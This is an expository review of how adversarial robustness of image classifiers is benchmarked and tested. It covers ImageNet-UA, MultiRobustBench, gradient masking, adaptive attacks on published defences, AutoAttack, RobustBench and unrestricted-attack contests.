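An average can hide complete failure on one attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern image network, has a UA2 of 19.2% but classified none of the JPEG-attacked images correctly. The table lists each model's UA2 and its lowest accuracy on any of the eight attacks.

| Model and adversarial training | Unaltered | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large, none | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |
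| ViT-base, L∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ at 4/255 | 76.1% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, none | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, none | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |

UA2 is the right score for an attacker who picks a method at random. An attacker who can try all eight would use only the JPEG attack against ConvNeXt-V2-large. However, each model's lowest score across the attacks barely separates the last four models in the table, while UA2 shows large differences between them. A benchmark on which nearly every model scores zero gives researchers little help in choosing what to try next.

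Averages are also sensitive to the choice of attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training because it raised ResNet-50's average score from 1.6% to 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for L∞. But this lead comes entirely from JPEG, on which the L2 network scored 39.7% and the L∞ network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 network averages 10.2% and the L∞ network 10.4%. If the designers had put JPEG among the tuning attacks instead, L2 training would have shown no advantage in this comparison. L2 training also scored higher in the 2019 version, but JPEG was one of the six attacks in that version too.

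An attacker can do more damage by choosing a different attack for each image. An image then counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured this for CIFAR-10 networks with the eight core attacks and four others. A network trained against L∞ changes averaged 48.7% accuracy across the attacks, and its lowest accuracy was 6.3%, against a warping attack called StAdv. Its accuracy fell to 1.3% when the attacker could choose for each image. A network trained against L2 changes averaged 44.3%, with a low of 0.8%, and fell to 0.1% when the attacker could choose.

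In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model stays correct under small random changes. They argue that many applications only need to keep the risk of failure below some threshold, and they found that adversarial training usually improves this probability as well as worst-case accuracy. Random changes model bad weather reasonably well but attackers poorly. Across the ImageNet-UA attacks, the ordinary ResNet-50 got 55.2% of images right when the hidden variables were set at random, but only 1.6% when they were optimised. The L2-trained network scored lower with random settings, at 43.2%, mainly because it was less accurate on unaltered images.

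DINOv2's top score in the table may be too high. In a separate test, ordinary PGD with an L∞ limit of 2/255 left the model with 16.7% accuracy, and raising the limit to 8/255 only lowered this to 14.4%. The same increase cut an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 46.8% to 23.9%. Quadrupling the limit should do much more harm than it did to DINOv2, which suggests that PGD was missing errors. Kaufmann and colleagues then used stronger searches from AutoAttack, a standard collection of L∞ and L2 attacks, and DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at every limit, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost only a few points. All eight core attacks use the same basic search as PGD, so they may also have missed errors in DINOv2. The adversarially trained ViT-base, with a UA2 of 25.8% against DINOv2's 27.7%, may be more robust.

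### What raised the scores

Kaufmann and colleagues tested several ways to improve on plain adversarial training. They ran the methods that needed more compute on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so scores are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ at 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ at 4/255 with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
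| CIFAR-10, L∞ at 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ at 8/255 with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), perceptual with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-V1 with 198 million weights | 84.3% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-V2 with 198 million weights | 85.8% | 19.1% |

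*PixMix* mixes training images with fractals and other intricate pictures. Used alone, in a smaller network, it reached a UA2 of only 15.0%. Adding it to adversarial training raised UA2 by 6 to 8 points and also improved accuracy on unaltered images, which is unusual because making a model more robust normally lowers that accuracy. PixMix may help because several test attacks also lay patterns over the picture. If so, it may help less against other kinds of attack.

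*Perceptual adversarial training* replaces the lp norm with an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. The estimate compares the internal signals that the pictures produce in an image classifier, because pictures that look alike tend to produce similar signals. Training then searches for the worst image within a limit on this estimated difference. One such limit might cover warping, recolouring and pixel changes. The gain over the L2 baseline was only 1.2 points, but the network kept more of its ordinary accuracy.

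Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal based a training method, *variation regularisation*, on their theorem. It adds a penalty for variation to the training loss. Combined with perceptual training, it raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.6 points.

In the 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, adding this penalty to L∞ training raised accuracy from 1.3% to 5.1% when the attacker could choose the best of twelve attacks for each image. Most of the improvement in average accuracy came from StAdv and a recolouring attack. The average over the eight core attacks rose only from 51.4% to 51.9%. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also tried a penalty that needs less computation, which measures how much random noise moves the network's outputs and involves no search. It reached 8.4% against the per-image attacker, the highest figure in that comparison, but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points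 on unaltered images and by 10.4 points against the L∞ attack used in training.

More data also helped. CIFAR-10 networks reached a UA2 of about 51% when adversarially trained on a generated dataset a thousand times the size of the original. A method that learns what noise to train on, so as to resist several lp attacks at once, also reached about 51%. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this second result as a rise from 21.4% to 51.1%, but the 21.4% comes from an L2 network that was far from their best. Another L2 network in the same paper scored 45.8%, so the gain looks more like 5 points.

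The most surprising gains came without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from ConvNeXt-V1 mainly in a new normalisation layer and in *self-supervised pretraining*, in which a network learns from unlabelled images before it learns to classify. V2 beat V1 at all three sizes tested and scored nearly twice as high at the largest, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the new layer. Larger V2 models also did better than smaller ones, with diminishing returns. General progress in computer vision therefore seems to bring some robustness to unseen attacks. Ordinary training has done little for robustness to small-norm attacks, and ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 0.0% against L∞ changes of 4/255.

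### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues, instead allows defenders to train on the test attacks. It describes each test as a game in which attackers have a set of attacks and the defender knows about all, some or none of them. Its leaderboard covers only CIFAR-10 and lists the percentage of the attacks used to train each defence. None of the 16 defences had been trained on every attack.

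The nine attacks are L1, L2 and L∞ changes, recolouring, two kinds of warping (StAdv and Elastic), two kinds of JPEG attack, and changes within a perceptual limit. Each comes in 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations.

The main score is the *competitiveness ratio*. For one attack at one strength, it is

100 × (the model's accuracy) / (the accuracy of a specialist)

The specialist is a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained on exactly that attack. Its accuracy is averaged over three runs. If the specialist scores 60% and the model 30%, the ratio is 50. A model with a better architecture can exceed 100. The comparison resembles UAR, but UAR adds up accuracies across distortion sizes before dividing, so the total can hide a collapse at one size. Dai and colleagues compute all 180 ratios, then report their average and minimum.

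The best average was 67.76, while the best minimum was 3.30. The three defences with the best minimum ranked only fourth, fifth and sixth on the average and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, so choosing by one ranking would have meant missing the best defences on the other.

Warping attacks were the hardest to resist. The best average ratio any model achieved was 38.48 on Elastic and 50.35 on StAdv. In further experiments with perceptual training, the average ratio rose as training went on but the minimum fell, which showed that the two rankings can diverge even for one method. The researchers traced the fall to the Elastic attack. Adding a million generated images raised the average to 69.14, higher than any model on the leaderboard, but barely improved the minimum.

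Here, the smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally beat the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on both measures. Dai and colleagues think large networks are more likely to overfit to the attack they train on. Size did help the ConvNeXt-V2 models, but they had no adversarial training and so no attack to overfit to. The datasets also differed, and nobody has run an experiment that would separate these explanations.

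Later work has not closed the gap between average and worst-case scores. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing framework, puts worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first among five research gaps, while describing average robustness as improving. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from defences against diverse attacks as limited so far, and larger models and groups of models as too expensive for most practical uses.

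### Keeping the attacks unseen

Both benchmarks publish their attacks, and anyone can train on them. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained on 17 attacks from ImageNet-UA, including all eight core ones, plus a perceptual attack and three lp attacks. Their method trains on one attack at a time and learns which choice most improves overall robustness. On CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy against the 18 non-lp attacks from 35.9% to 50.7%. The researchers legitimately present this as a result about known attacks, but the trained network can no longer have a valid UA2 score. The rule against training on the test attacks depends on defenders' honesty, since someone could train the same way, not disclose it, and report an impressive score.

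Even honest defenders can overfit to the core attacks without training on them, for example by trying twenty ideas and publishing the one with the highest UA2. The eleven tuning attacks are meant to prevent this, but they work only if defenders use them to make their choices and run the eight core attacks once, at the end.

Even then, the tuning attacks resemble the test attacks. Fog is similar to Snow, Polkadot to Kaleidoscope, and Whirlpool to Elastic. One team wrote nearly all of them to the same recipe, so generalising from the eleven tuning attacks to the eight test attacks is easier than generalising to an attack designed by someone else. Dai and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 position paper that when a defence resists one attack, theory offers little help in predicting which others it will resist.

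To keep the attacks fast, Kaufmann and colleagues also left out brute-force searches, such as trying every rotation, and attacks that use generative models to make images. The remaining attacks depend on gradients and are much weaker without them. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny scored 12.2% when the attacks used its own gradients, 67.7% on images made to fool a ResNet-50, and 74.7% when the hidden variables were random. A defence could therefore score well by blocking the gradient without correcting any errors, so defenders must keep the gradient available. MultiRobustBench similarly accepts only models that classify images without randomness or a search step. These restrictions make the scores more trustworthy but leave some kinds of defence untested.

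The hidden variables in ImageNet-UA's attacks still have a norm limit. The Snow attacker, for example, can brighten flakes up to a set total but can't put a sticker on a sign or remove the sign from the scene. ImageNet-UA therefore replaces one small perturbation set with eight sets of different shapes. This broadens the test, but a defender who knew all eight sets could still train on them, as they could with the single set.

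One remedy is to keep the test attacks secret. An organiser would collect finished models, run private attacks on them and publish only the scores. White-box attacks need the model's weights, which companies may refuse to hand over. Other researchers could not check whether the secret attacks leave the correct label unchanged, and the Glitch results show that this needs checking. The organiser would also have to limit submissions, because defenders would otherwise learn about the attacks from their scores.

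Another way is to rotate the attacks. The organiser would use a new set for a year, then publish it for study and training and replace it with another. This fits the meaning of "unseen" well, because the defence is finished before the attack becomes public. Dai and colleagues planned to add new attacks to MultiRobustBench as they appeared, and its website explains how to contribute one, but the site lists the same nine attacks as the 2023 paper. DINOv2's fall to 0.0% showed that the organiser would need to renew the search method as well as the distortions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) could help with the search method. It introduces AttackBench, which ranks gradient-based attacks by effectiveness and efficiency on a leaderboard that its makers keep up to date.

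Rotating the attacks requires repeated computation, because scores from different years can't be meaningfully compared unless the organiser also runs the new attacks on the old models. The eight core attacks take 740 gradient steps per image at a single distortion level, compared with 50 for the L∞ attack in the same paper. Dai and colleagues did not have the resources to extend their 180 attacks from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet even once.

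## How do robustness evaluations of image classifiers go wrong?

An attack on a classifier can fail because the classifier makes no errors within the limit, or because it does make errors and the attack misses them, as PGD did with DINOv2. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Networks with deliberate defences are harder to test than ordinary ones like DINOv2, because many changes meant to protect a network also disrupt the attacks used to test it.

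The most common fault is *gradient masking*, in which a defence hides the gradient an attack uses to find the classifier's errors but does not remove those errors.

### A classifier that rounds its input

In a toy example, each image is a single number, its brightness, between 0 and 1. A classifier rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth, then answers "bright" if the result is 0.5 or more and "dark" otherwise. It correctly labels an image with brightness 0.47 as bright. The attacker may change the brightness by up to 0.031.

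Changing the brightness very slightly from 0.47 doesn't change the loss, because 0.469 and 0.471 also round to 0.5. The gradient is zero at every brightness except the few borders where the rounded value jumps. PGD therefore has no direction to move in, and the tester records a failed attack. But an attack could have succeeded, because a brightness of 0.44 is within the limit and rounds to 0.4, which the classifier labels "dark".

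Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get round such a defence by approximating the gradient:

1. Run the classifier as it is, with the rounding.
2. When computing the gradient, pretend that the rounding step returned its input unchanged.
3. Move the input in the direction this gives, and repeat.

In the example, the score for "bright" rises with the rounded brightness, so the approximate gradient points towards a darker image, and the attack soon reaches 0.44. The approximation makes each update slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more updates. The real rounding has to stay in the first step, because replacing the troublesome part in both places made the attack far weaker against some defences, or made it fail completely.

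An attacker with only black-box access can compare the outputs for inputs of 0.42 and 0.52, which round to different values, and see which direction to change the input.

Randomness causes a different problem. Suppose a defence resizes every image by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker can draw n random transformations t₁ to tₙ and follow the average gradient:

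(1/n) × [∇L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇L(tₙ(x))]

Changes that work only for one size tend to cancel out, and those that work for most sizes remain.

### Re-testing published defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two, whose claims held up, both used adversarial training.

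Researchers responded by testing defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence. The share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined thirteen recent defences from top conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They got round all thirteen with attack methods that were already well known.

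The table gives robust accuracy for three of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, followed by four from the later paper. The random resizing result is for ImageNet and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Why the original tests missed errors | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns pixel values into strings of 0s and 1s | 80% | 30% |
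| Random resizing and padding | Attack covered only a few random settings | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Gradient fades in a very long computation | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Output jumps after tiny changes | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Numerical errors spoil the gradient | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Attack took only ten steps | 48.4% | 0% |
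| Mixup inference | Attack averaged finished attacks, not gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |

Thermometer encoding works much like the rounding example. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In its designers' own tests, images made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who sees the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't. The re-tested accuracy of 30% is also well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained the network on the same weak attack they used for testing, so it had learned to resist little else.

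Ensemble diversity, a defense that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers, didn't obviously hide any gradients. Tramèr and colleagues started with the designers' own attack, at an L∞ limit of 0.01, and tripled its step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, 250 steps cut it to 10%, and adding three random starts per image cut it to 7%. They then used an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards it. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

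Some defences reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested added noise to each image and rejected the image if the network's scores shifted too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Those attacks used PGD, which makes a network abnormally confident in its wrong answer, so the images were easy to catch. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary photograph from another class and searched for a change to the input that would make the network's scores match those for the photograph. The detector caught 17% of these attacks. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, so it flagged genuine images more often than attacks.

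A re-test can refute a claim about a defense without reducing its robust accuracy to zero. Mixup inference, for example, blends each input with other images before classifying it. The underlying network had 42.5% robust accuracy without the blending and 43.9% with it, so the blending added almost no robustness.

### How one defence failed

k-Winners-Take-All is an unusually clear case because its designers meant to disrupt the gradient. In each layer, the network keeps only its strongest signals, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image changes which signals survive, and the output jumps. The gradient describes only the small flat region around the current image and gives no information about what lies beyond the next jump.

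The network's designers tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps. They also attacked it with images made to fool an independently trained copy, and called this the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally, and the best attacks of this type usually succeed less than half the time. Nobody had tried an attack that used the network's own outputs.

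The first attack ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss swung up and down and successes seemed to come by chance. The second attack took 100 steps, each time estimating the average slope of the loss around the image from 20,000 random nearby points. Accuracy fell to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version and to 0% for the other. Ordinary adversarial training would have done much better, so the defence had made the network less robust.

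This attack used about two million samples per image. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a defence is no better for making attacks take more computation, because a network is no more robust if finding an error takes ten seconds instead of one. This is right when the claim is that no errors exist within the limit, but a defender who claims only to increase the computation an attack needs would need a different test.

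### A checklist for testers

Carlini and colleagues turned lessons like these into a checklist for testing defences. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through it item by item. The re-tests include examples of most of the faults the checks can catch.

| Check | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|
| State a precise threat model | A claim too vague to refute |
| Report accuracy on unaltered images | Robustness gained by giving up ordinary accuracy |
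| Use adaptive attacks | Attacks that ignore the defence |
| Don't rely on the one-step attack | A search too weak to find errors |
| Include attacks not used in training | Resistance to one attack only, as with thermometer encoding |
| Use several different kinds of attack | Similar attacks that all fail for the same reason |
| Check that attacks have converged | A search that stops too early, as with ensemble diversity |
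| Compare with black-box attacks and random search | Gradient masking, if these do better than the adaptive attack |
| Plot attack success against the size of the change | Gradient masking, if large changes still fail |
| Run basic sanity tests | Mistakes in the attack's code or settings |
| Describe the attacks fully | Settings that others can't check or repeat |

The error-correcting defence's accuracy fell steeply as the perturbation limit grew, and its designers misread this as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at an L∞ limit of 0.5. Perturbations that large can turn every picture plain grey, so the attack had to be failing.

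A paper can also tick off an item on an evaluation checklist without doing the check properly. Under "state a precise threat model", *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* lists techniques its defence does not use, such as a detector or masked gradients, but does not specify there what the attacker may do. Almost all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had come with some form of adaptive test, but the designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

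### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took a different approach. They thought evaluations kept failing because testers had to choose the attack settings by hand for every defence, so they built a suite, AutoAttack, that needs no such choices. It combines four attacks:

- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the limit, checks its progress at intervals, and halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent moves raised the loss or if it has stopped finding better points. It then restarts from the best point so far.
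- The second uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and looks only at the network's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail.

The second attack needs its own loss because the usual one, cross-entropy, can mask gradients by itself. Suppose a network with three classes gives the correct one a score of 300 and the others 100 and 50. The probability it assigns to the correct class is so close to 1 that a computer rounds the difference away, and the gradient becomes zero. Dividing all the scores by 100 would change none of the network's answers, but the probability would drop to about 82% and the gradient would return. Croce and Hein's loss is unaffected by such scaling:

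loss = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

It equals −200/250 = −0.8 for the original scores and −2/2.5 = −0.8 for the smaller ones.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that always give the same answer to the same image. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the figure its designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised networks, using averaged gradients. All nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

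The table shows robust accuracy (%) for five CIFAR-10 networks, three of which carry the name of their designers' first author.

| Network | Reported | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
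| Chan | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

The three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on the network from Mądry and colleagues, whose adversarial training does not mask gradients. On each of the other four networks, at least one attack misses most of the errors that another finds. A tester who ran only the improved PGD with the usual loss would have measured 89.5% robust accuracy for Pang's network instead of zero.

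### RobustBench and its entry rules

AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, the public leaderboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, explain that they admit only defences that a standard test can measure reliably. There are three rules:

- The network's gradient must not generally be zero. Otherwise a tester needs either black-box attacks, which tend to be weaker, or an approximation made by hand for that defence.
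- The network must not use randomness when it classifies. Averaged gradients don't always defeat random defences, and when answers vary from run to run, robust accuracy itself needs a new definition.
- The network must not run an optimisation loop for each image, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

These rules can exclude good defences. The second rule, for example, excludes randomised smoothing, even though it comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues preferred a reliable leaderboard to one open to all defences, and said they would relax the rules if reliable tests for the excluded defences appeared.

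A 2024 dispute illustrated the risk with randomised defences. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan fed a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and combined predictions from its inner layers. They reported AutoAttack results close to those of the best adversarially trained networks, without adversarial training. Attacks on their network also produced changes that looked like the target class, which seemed to show that its gradients were meaningful. Jie Zhang and colleagues re-tested the defence and found that its randomness and method of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive attacks then removed most of the claimed robustness.

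Even among defences that meet the rules, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It measured 18.5% robust accuracy for k-Winners-Take-All, but Croce and colleagues cut this to 7.4% just by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. Square Attack had already left this network's accuracy more than 10 points lower than the gradient attacks had. AutoAttack now prints a warning when that gap exceeds 0.2 points. The leaderboard also accepts results from outside attacks and shows the lowest accuracy found.

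In the 2020 tests, the best CIFAR-10 network kept 59.5% accuracy under attack at an L∞ limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 defences, most of them from RobustBench, using 1,000 images for each. The highest accuracy under attack was 67.8% on CIFAR-10 at the same limit and 53.9% on ImageNet at 4/255. They tested only some of the defences on RobustBench, so the leaderboard's records may be higher.

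### Faulty attacks

Robustness evaluations sometimes go wrong because of faults in the attack software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* describes AttackBench, a ranking that compared 102 attacks on nine networks. For each network, AttackBench took the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each image, and scored every attack by how close it came to this combined best result. AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Other attacks crashed under certain conditions or mishandled class labels.

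Many libraries return the last image an attack tried instead of the best one, so an attack can find an image that the classifier gets wrong, move past it and be recorded as a failure. AttackBench keeps the best image. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues proposed automatic indicators of attack failure, which help testers find and fix a broken attack before crediting the defence with robustness.

Scionis and colleagues built on AttackBench by combining attacks that search for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. If the smallest change found for an image is 0.4, the network counts as correct on that image at any limit below 0.4 and wrong at any higher one. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every limit. This matters because rankings depend on the limit. When the researchers varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the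 ranking.

They chose their combinations automatically, adding whichever attack brought the most improvement for the computation it used. At the standard limits, with 12,000 passes through the network per image, the combinations measured robust accuracy an average of 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack for L2 changes and 0.6 points lower for L1. AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points for L∞, the most heavily studied setting. These differences are much smaller than the 30-point errors of 2020, which suggests that AutoAttack measures the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained networks quite well. But every attack in the new combinations uses gradients, so they can't fairly test a defence that masks them.

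### Can defenders overfit to the standard attacks?

AutoAttack is public and fixed, so designers can run it as often as they like while developing a defence. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if someone builds it after the defence is complete. AutoAttack computes new changes to the images for each network, but its methods don't adapt to newer defences, so in this respect it resembles a static test set.

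k-Winners-Take-All shows how large the resulting error can be. AutoAttack left one version of it with 18.5% accuracy, while the attack designed for the defence left another with 0.16%. Its designers hadn't tuned it to AutoAttack, which came later. Someone who tried fifty designs and published the one with the best AutoAttack score would tend to pick out errors of this kind, even with no intention to cheat.

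The warning on RobustBench helps only if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail. A defence that blocked both would not trigger it, and Croce and colleagues cite a published example of a trivial defence that defeats gradient attacks and some black-box ones. As of 2021, the warning had marked only one entry on the leaderboard.

Attacks can also overfit to the defences they are tested on. Researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same two well-known defended networks that the best and second-best results on one of the networks differed by only 0.03 points. Scionis and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their combinations on 17 defences and testing them on 13 others, where the combinations did almost equally well. All 30 defences predate the combinations, so this doesn't show how well the combinations would work against a defence tuned to resist them.

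Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested. They wrote this in 2020, before AI agents could study a defence and write an attack for it.

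## If perturbations need not be small, what counts as a fair attack?

Without a small norm limit, a tester cannot assume that the original image's label still applies, so a benchmark needs another way to separate real failures from meaningless ones. Researchers have asked people what the altered input shows, checked that the input still functions as intended, or, for language models, judged whether the output is harmful.

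### Starting from the attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that the rules of a test should follow from what real attackers want and can do. They sorted attackers by the inputs each may submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody could detect | None found |
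| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | Getting past face recognition while guards watch the entrance |
| Any input that delivers a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping or a wide border, so pirates make large, obvious changes. A benchmark that allowed only invisible changes would miss these attacks.

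Papers on small perturbations often warn that someone could subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that it is much easier to knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Neither attack requires the classifier to mislabel anything, because no sign is left visible, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. When an attacker has an easier route like this, testing the classifier alone is a poor measure of the whole system's security.

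They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so it makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in the paper. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether attackers could easily find and repeat them, and that designers should estimate how often they will face an attacker. In one comparison he cited, a defence was worth its loss of accuracy on unaltered images only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

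To show how much the choice of rules matters, Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had largely resisted L∞ changes of up to 0.3. The attacker could change the background by any amount, but not the digit or the pixels next to it. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which consisted of drawing a line across the image at a random angle, required no access to the network's weights and typically took only six tries to cause an error.

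### Agreement among people

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, provided that people agreed on what it showed. The organisers chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because people can do it reliably with almost any picture and ordinary networks already do it perfectly on normal photographs, but it is too hard for a hand-written program without machine learning.

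At least three people would label each submitted image, saying whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. They could answer "definitely" only if they were confident that no other labeller would disagree. An image would count only if all of them were certain that it showed one and not the other. The object would also have to be real, fully in view and large enough to fill half the picture. Kaufmann and colleagues, by contrast, had people check only a sample of the ImageNet-UA attacks.

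A defence could label an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It lost if it made a single *confident mistake*, which meant giving one label when every labeller gave the other. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the organisers required each model to correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs. They did not limit abstentions on attackers' images.

The contest was to run as follows:

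1. Defenders publish their code and trained model, which must withstand every adversarial image submitted so far.
2. Every few weeks, a review board "stakes" the most promising defences by offering a small prize for breaking each one. Teams can also put up the money for their own defence.
3. Attackers study the model and submit up to ten images a day.
4. The organisers publish the images at the end of each week and send them to the labellers. Defenders can appeal if they think an image is ambiguous.
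5. The first defence to survive for 90 days after it is staked wins half of the total prize money. The other half is for attackers.

The limit of ten images a day saves labelling costs without weakening attackers much. They have the model, so they can try millions of images on their own computers and submit only those that fool it.

Before opening the contest, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: rotations and shifts, an L∞ attack and an L2 attack. They expected some defences to beat these attacks without being robust, and wrote one themselves to show this. It added random noise to the image and reported every answer with a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. The noise stopped the L2 attack, and gradient masking stopped the L∞ attack. The defence could not stop the rotations and shifts, because that attack tried every combination of the two.

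The scores below, from the project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, show accuracy when each model answers on 80% of the images.

| Model | Unaltered | Rotations and shifts | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

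Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato's entry appeared to complete the warm-up. In an April 2020 notice preserved by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the organisers wrote that they were verifying the result and preparing to launch the full contest. As of December 2025, the project's code had last changed in September 2020, according to the software catalogue Good First Issue. The full contest seems never to have opened, so nobody knows whether any defence would have lasted 90 days.

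Winning would demonstrate only some of the abilities that a system's users might need. The labelling rules exclude bicycles that are partly hidden or far away, but a car's camera captures such bicycles all the time. Allowing a system to abstain also suits some products better than others. A home assistant can ask its owner to repeat an unclear request, but a car at speed may have no safe way to abstain.

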